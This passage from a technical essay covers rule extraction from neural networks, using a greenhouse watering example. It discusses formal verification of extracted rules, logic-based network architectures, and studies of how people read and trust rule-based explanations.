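Rudin argues that an approximation that differs from the network does not explain it. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and users cannot tell which ones, they have no reason to trust any of them. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the network unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead.

The 1997 translation is exact, so the grower could run the rules instead of the network. But the grower would gain nothing, because the rules are just as hard to understand. Rudin's objection therefore applies mainly to the repaired rules, which no longer match the network exactly because they were changed to make them readable.

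The objection is less convincing if the user knows where the rules disagree with the network. If nearly all the disagreements fall under one rule about cold nights, the grower can ignore that rule and rely on the others. The intervals that Johansson and colleagues attach to each rule provide this kind of information, but they do not help when a rule gives the same answer as the network for a different reason.

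Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions, which can reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a model that adds up one readable curve per input. Predictors built from explanations of the black box came close to its performance. The paper leaves the debate open, because a fidelity score cannot show whether people affected by a decision can contest it.

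### Proving that a rule holds

Testing can find a counterexample to a rule but cannot prove that there is none. Wurm, in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to find such a proof. A rule in this framework has the form

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x)),$$

where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input and $\psi$ is a condition on the output of the network $N$. The rule applies to the network only if it is true for every possible input. Wurm distinguishes several types:

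- Propositional rules use intervals on single inputs or outputs, such as "temperature is between 25 and 30".
- Oblique rules can also use weighted sums, such as "0.2T − 0.1M is greater than 3".
- M-of-N rules count how many conditions hold.
- Monotonicity rules compare two inputs.

Fuzzy rules belong to the last type. The rule "If temperature is high and moisture is low, then water is plentiful" has no sharp boundary at which it becomes false, so Wurm would read it as "a day that is at least as hot and at least as dry as another gets at least as much water". This reading makes the rule either true or false but discards the membership functions.

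In the small greenhouse network, the signs of the weights are enough to prove this statement. The first hidden unit rises with temperature, falls with moisture, and adds water. The second falls with temperature, rises with moisture, and subtracts water. More heat and less moisture therefore always increase the output. When the signs are mixed, they are not enough to prove such a statement.

For ReLU networks, Wurm proved that checking any of these types of rule is co-NP-complete. If a rule is false, someone who knows where it fails can show this quickly. Once we know which hidden units are on at that point, the network reduces to a linear formula, and we only need to solve linear inequalities to confirm the counterexample. Without that knowledge, we might have to try every pattern of on and off units. An algorithm that settled every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP.

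The proof builds a network from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables. The network outputs 1 for some input if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise its output is always below 1. Checking the rule "the output is below 1" would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and many practical rules may be much easier to check. *Prophecy* (2025), for example, extracts rules from a network and passes them to Marabou, a program that tries to prove them.

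A more basic question for logistic networks is whether any algorithm can always decide if a rule holds. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that answering this question is equivalent to solving an open problem about arithmetic with the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018) proves that, under mild assumptions, such an algorithm exists for networks with a single hidden layer, such as those in the 1997 translation.

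Wurm also asks whether a set of rules fully determines a network. A set is consistent if some network satisfies all its rules, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Monotonicity rules are always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network that gives the same output for every input satisfies them all. Fuzzy rules read as monotonicity rules can therefore be true of a network without determining most of its behaviour.

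Even with the other three types, no finite set of rules can completely determine a ReLU network unless the network's output is constant. In a small enough region, each if-part holds either everywhere or nowhere. We can then rearrange the network's outputs slightly within that region without breaking any rule.

The theorem does not contradict the exact translations. A rule from 1997 contributes to a sum and is not by itself a true-or-false statement about the output. The linear formulas of Setiono and colleagues relate the output to the input, which the conclusions of Wurm's rules cannot do. The theorem also depends on an output that changes gradually, so it does not rule out complete rule lists for class labels.

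### Networks with readable weights

We can avoid extraction altogether by building a network from logical operations. Leandro, in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses units that add their weighted inputs and a bias, then cut the total off at 0 and 1. With two weights of 1, the bias determines the operation:

$$\text{bias } {-1}: \ \max(0,\,a+b-1), \qquad \text{bias } 0: \ \min(1,\,a+b).$$

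The first is "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, and the second is "or". If the temperature is high to degree 0.75 and the moisture is low to degree 0.5, "and" gives 0.25 and "or" gives 1. A weight of −1 negates an input if the bias changes to match, and a weight of 0 removes the input.

Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.37, which match none of these operations. Leandro compares three ways of driving the weights to −1, 0 or 1, with ten runs on each of six data sets:

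- Levenberg–Marquardt training, a method that also uses information about the curvature of the error, succeeded in 39 of 60 runs when combined with shortcut connections between layers.
- Straight-through estimation computes with rounded weights while adjusting unrounded copies. It succeeded every time.
- A penalty on values between the whole numbers also succeeded every time, but on five data sets it produced networks that gave every case the same answer.

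Whole-number weights are not always enough, because the bias has to fit too. When it doesn't, Leandro searches for the closest formula, which brings back the approximation the design was meant to avoid.

The best result came from MONK-3, an artificial data set about robots. With the values written out, the formula is "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue". It describes its network perfectly, but it classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, not all of them. The other 2.8% are the 12 robots out of 432 that have an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. The formula rejects them, but the true rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword. Leandro attributes these errors to wrong labels, but MONK-3 has wrong labels only in its training data.

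This run was much better than usual. The same method averaged 71.4% accuracy on MONK-3, and no method averaged higher on any of the data sets. Leandro also presents a five-input formula for heart disease that correctly identified 21 of 24 patients with the disease and had an accuracy of 85.0%. Its training method averaged 60.0% over ten runs with no variation, so the 85.0% run cannot have been one of those ten.

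### Networks that learn rules

Perreault and colleagues use layers of AND and OR units like those described earlier. After training, an algorithm replaces each weight with −1, 0 or 1, whichever gives the smallest error, and then removes unnecessary conditions.

They tested these neural logic networks on two data sets with known rules. Tic-tac-toe has eight rules. In monk2, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. Expressing this takes 15 rules, one for each pair of attributes, and each rule has six conditions. They compared the networks with methods including the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which uses similar units but adds up its rules with numeric weights, and optimal decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

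| Data set | Method | F1 score | Rules | Known rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Neural logic network | 100 | 8.0 | 100% |
| Tic-tac-toe | RRL | 100 | 313.6 | 75% |
| Tic-tac-toe | Decision diagram | 83.85 | 29.8 | 0% |
| monk2 | Neural logic network | 79.22 | 18.6 | 53.3% |
| monk2 | RRL | 95.26 | 101.0 | 0% |
| monk2 | Decision diagram | 66.67 | 16.6 | 20% |

The tic-tac-toe result is excellent. On monk2, the neural logic network recovered an average of 8 of the 15 known rules, so more than half of its 18.6 rules were not among the known ones. The paper's figure of 24% for excess rules seems to compare only the totals, 18.6 and 15. RRL was far more accurate on monk2 but recovered none of the known rules, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the right rules. A single M-of-N rule, "exactly 2 of the 6", would have covered the whole task, but AND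 and OR units cannot express counting compactly.

Logical units do not guarantee readable rules either. On census data about income, the neural logic network needed 69.2 rules with an average size of 22.5. Its F1 score was 65.38, compared with 80.31 for RRL.

When the rules are short, a reader can find mistakes in them directly. Perreault and colleagues merged several networks for a data set of 400 people and selected four rules that identify chronic kidney disease without error in those same people. One of the rules is "IF the patient has diabetes, THEN the patient has chronic kidney disease". Many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys, so a doctor would immediately recognise the rule as a peculiarity of the sample. The model certainly works this way, because the rule is part of it.

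However, a logical network trained on the same data, like a network with fixed fuzzy terms, would replace the grower's current network without explaining it. To get an explanation, the grower would have to train the logical network on the current network's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) does this with networks of logic gates, which perform worse than conventional networks on several tabular data sets and do not reliably catch up when made larger. The logical network would still only approximate the original, so the grower would again have to measure its fidelity.

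## Do people understand the repaired rules better?

Papers on extracted fuzzy rules usually count rules and conditions, or measure how far apart the fuzzy sets are, instead of testing how well people understand the rules. Most of the experiments below used crisp rules or decision trees, but what they tested matters for fuzzy rules too. A grower may want to work out how much water the rules will give tomorrow, decide whether to believe them, or spot a rule that is wrong.

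Making rules more comprehensible doesn't guarantee that they become more plausible, or vice versa. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The rule "always water" is as comprehensible as a rule can be, but few growers would accept it as an explanation.

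### Working out what the rules predict

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and gave them crisp rules about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens. The invented setting kept participants from relying on prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation against them, or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference.

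The table shows how much longer correct answers took as the rules became more complex:

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately, by name | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 1.9 | 0.9 |

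Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The paper's text says that length had a significant effect only for foods, but its table shows stronger evidence for medicines, so the two are probably swapped in the text.

A new concept took readers as much time as five or six extra lines. This counts against repairs that shorten the rules by moving the difficulty into new terms, such as "total 7" in a network with two hidden layers or "similar to the second weight vector". Participants were also faster when the rules spelled the concept out each time than when the rules gave it a name. However, the grower already knows roughly what "high temperature" means, so a familiar word may slow them much less than a concept about aliens.

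None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing more wrong answers. They analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing, but some may have found the rules hard to read.

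Questions about a change were the hardest. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter of the odds for prediction questions when the topic was medicines, and about a fifth when it was foods. A grower who asks what would happen if tomorrow were five degrees hotter is asking about a change. An i-or rule makes that question even harder to answer because the effect of five degrees depends on all the other conditions.

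### How much of the rule base a reader needs

Participants in that study could look for the line that applied and skip the rest. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied how much this matters for decision trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 end points. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question mattered most, more than the number of end points or branches.

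If the same holds for rules, counting them underestimates how hard an additive fuzzy system is to read. A reader follows only one path through a tree, but in the 1997 translation every rule fires to some degree for every input, so the reader needs all of them to work out the output. With 96 rules, the reader needs 96 firing strengths to work out the watering for a single day.

Other fuzzy systems are easier in this respect. With two inputs and three words for each, a full grid has nine rules. If no more than two words apply to any reading, at most four rules fire at once. An index called Average Fired Rules measures how many rules fire at once on average. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* found that rule bases with a low value on this index also had a low value on another index, which measures how well a rule base satisfies certain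 logical properties. This shows that the two indexes are related, but the comparison did not test whether readers understood the rules better.

The layout of the rules also affects how well people understand them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. Participants classified cases, checked statements about a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which they also found easiest to use. All were business students with no experience of any of the formats, so the study gives little evidence about specialists.

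Nine greenhouse rules with shared words fit into a table with three rows for temperature and three columns for moisture. The grower would still have to blend neighbouring cells when a temperature is partly medium and partly high. The i-or rules don't fit such a table, because their conditions have no separate cases to put in the rows and columns.

### Seven plus or minus two

Researchers often use the number seven to justify a limit on rule length, as Vasilakakis and Iakovidis do for their endoscopy rules. The number comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviews experiments on two different limits.

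One limit is how many levels of a single quality, such as pitch, people can tell apart without anything to compare it with. Listeners heard one tone at a time and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Across different qualities, people could reliably tell apart about 6.5 levels on average, ranging from about 3 for the curvature of a line to 15 for the position of a pointer.

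The other limit is on immediate memory. People who heard a list once could repeat about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five one-syllable words. Miller argued that memory holds a limited number of "chunks", or familiar units, and that people can put more information into each chunk by learning to group it. One person who practised translating groups of binary digits into other numbers could repeat about 40 binary digits.

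Neither experiment involved written rules. A reader with the rule on paper doesn't have to remember its conditions, and someone working through an i-or rule needs only one running result, however many conditions there are. The calculation is hard because few people can multiply odds in their heads, even with only three conditions.

It is also unclear what counts as one chunk. A botanist might read "Petal length is greater than approximately 4.9" as a single unit, "long petals", while somebody else might read it as several. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, the rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and accuracy did not clearly drop at 10.

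The limit on judging a single quality may be more relevant to the number of words used for one input. A grower who estimates the temperature by feel could probably not use ten words for it consistently. With a thermometer and a chart of the membership functions, the grower could use all the words on the chart. Miller called it a fundamental mistake to treat the two limits as one, and suspected that the recurring seven was only a coincidence.

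### Which rules people believe

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more plausible. They showed online workers pairs of rules that were about equally reliable but usually differed in length, and asked which was more plausible. One pair concerned edible mushrooms, with a single condition on odour in one rule and four conditions on other features in the other. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation from −1 to 1, where a positive value means that people preferred longer rules:

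| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms and showed no clear preference for the other two subjects. The mushroom result looks strongest, but it depends on only ten pairs of rules. The analysis also treats all 250 judgments as independent, although they came from 84 people, so the evidence is weaker than 250 independent judgments would provide.

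Part of the preference seems to come from misreading "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other, so an extra condition may seem to make a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had passed additional questions about "and". The preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28).

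If ordinary "and" causes this much trouble, the i-or is unlikely to do better, since it matches no everyday word.

Doctors have also preferred longer explanations. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, a 1993 study by Kononenko found that medical experts rejected decision tree rules as too short and preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which listed a weight for every measurement and sorted the measurements into evidence for and against. Naive Bayes multiplies odds, just as the i-or does, so these explanations were very close to i-or rules without the thresholds. The same presentation might suit the 1997 translation better than sentences such as "greater than approximately 137.5", though a doctor who likes an explanation can't necessarily predict the output from it.

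People can trust a rule for poor reasons when they see numbers attached to it. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, the percentage influenced their choices and the number of films did not. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is much more reliable because it comes from far more films. Readers could make the same mistake with fidelity by trusting a rule that matched the network on 20 days out of 20 more than one that matched it on 980 out of 1,000.

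People's preference for longer rules is not a good reason to write them. Kliegr analysed twenty cognitive biases in a doctoral thesis and argued that more concise rule models reduce many of them.

### Scores for readability

Researchers have tried to measure the readability of fuzzy systems with a single number. In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) used a web poll to compare the most common indexes with people's opinions. The answers varied widely, though some groups of users had similar views. They concluded that a numerical index is not enough and that a good index must adapt to the problem and the user. A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, proposes a framework for building such an index.

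An adaptable index makes sense if readers want different things, but it measures preferences, and the experiments on plausibility suggest that people can prefer rules they have misread. Measuring distinguishability cannot replace testing readers, because it compares only the curves. An index would be more convincing if it predicted how many mistakes people make when reading the rules.

### Finding a mistake in the model

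To find an error in the rules, a reader has to both follow them and know the subject, as a doctor would with the rule about diabetes and kidney disease. Participants in the alien experiments checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, but they could not have known whether the rules were right.

More detail can even make errors harder to catch. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others, which found that overly detailed explanations from systems that advise doctors increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

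The questions about "and" come closest to testing whether people notice an impossible if-part. One rule in each pair could never apply because its conditions could not both be true, so participants were supposed to prefer the other rule. Adding these questions raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many people evidently overlook a contradiction in a short rule. An impossible threshold in an i-or rule is a different problem, though, because the reader must not dismiss the condition.

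### Testing impossible values, bare numbers and misplaced words

Lage and colleagues, Piltaver and colleagues and Fürnkranz and colleagues did not vary whether a threshold lay within the input range, or whether a conclusion was a number or a word. The exact repairs would make a fair test of thresholds easy to set up, because they change the wording of a rule without changing what it computes. The first hidden unit of the small greenhouse network already has three such versions:

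| Version | Temperature above approx. | Moisture below approx. | Constant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | −22 | constant −3 |
| Shifted | 33.5 | 10.5 | default firing strength 0.15 |
| Shifted and rescaled, λ = 2 | 28 | 21.5 | default firing strength 0.15 |

Each participant would see one version, with the same short lesson on how to combine the conditions. A fourth group would see the formula 0.2T − 0.1M − 3, because the rules are hardly worth extracting if people do no better with them than with the formula. All four groups would then answer the same questions:

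- At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, does this rule add about 0, 2 or 5 litres? (The answer is 2.)
- Which increases the water more, 5 more degrees or soil that is 5 percentage points drier? (The 5 degrees, which add twice as much to the unit's total.)
- How plausible is the rule?

We could test whether people can find errors by reversing the sign of the moisture weight, so that the rule gives more water to wetter soil. In the original version, the faulty condition would be "moisture is greater than approximately 22", which looks more sensible than the correct "less than approximately −22". Readers who distrust impossible numbers would reject the correct rule and accept the faulty one. In the shifted version, the faulty condition would be "moisture is greater than approximately 54.5", and a grower should find it odd that the rule gives more water to very wet soil.

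To test how people read conclusions, participants could be given the firing strengths of the earlier two rules, whose conclusions are 5 and −4, and asked for the total. An answer of 1.14 litres instead of 1.6 would show that someone had averaged the numbers as if they were recommended amounts. Half of these participants would see "THEN 5" and the other half "THEN add up to 5 litres". A third group could see "THEN a large increase" and choose between rough amounts, which would test how much people understand from the words alone.

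A simple way to test the labels is to ask growers to predict the output of the same rules with and without the chart of membership functions. If "high" means what they think it means, they should do nearly as well without the chart. If the curves for "medium" and "high" nearly coincide, they would probably do much worse without it.

None of this would need a large study. About 90 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 70% on one question. If people failed the practice questions at the same rate as in the alien experiments, the study would need to recruit about 220 per version. The practice questions should use ordinary rules with "and", because screening people on i-or rules would exclude those who cannot read such rules, and the experiment needs to count those people.
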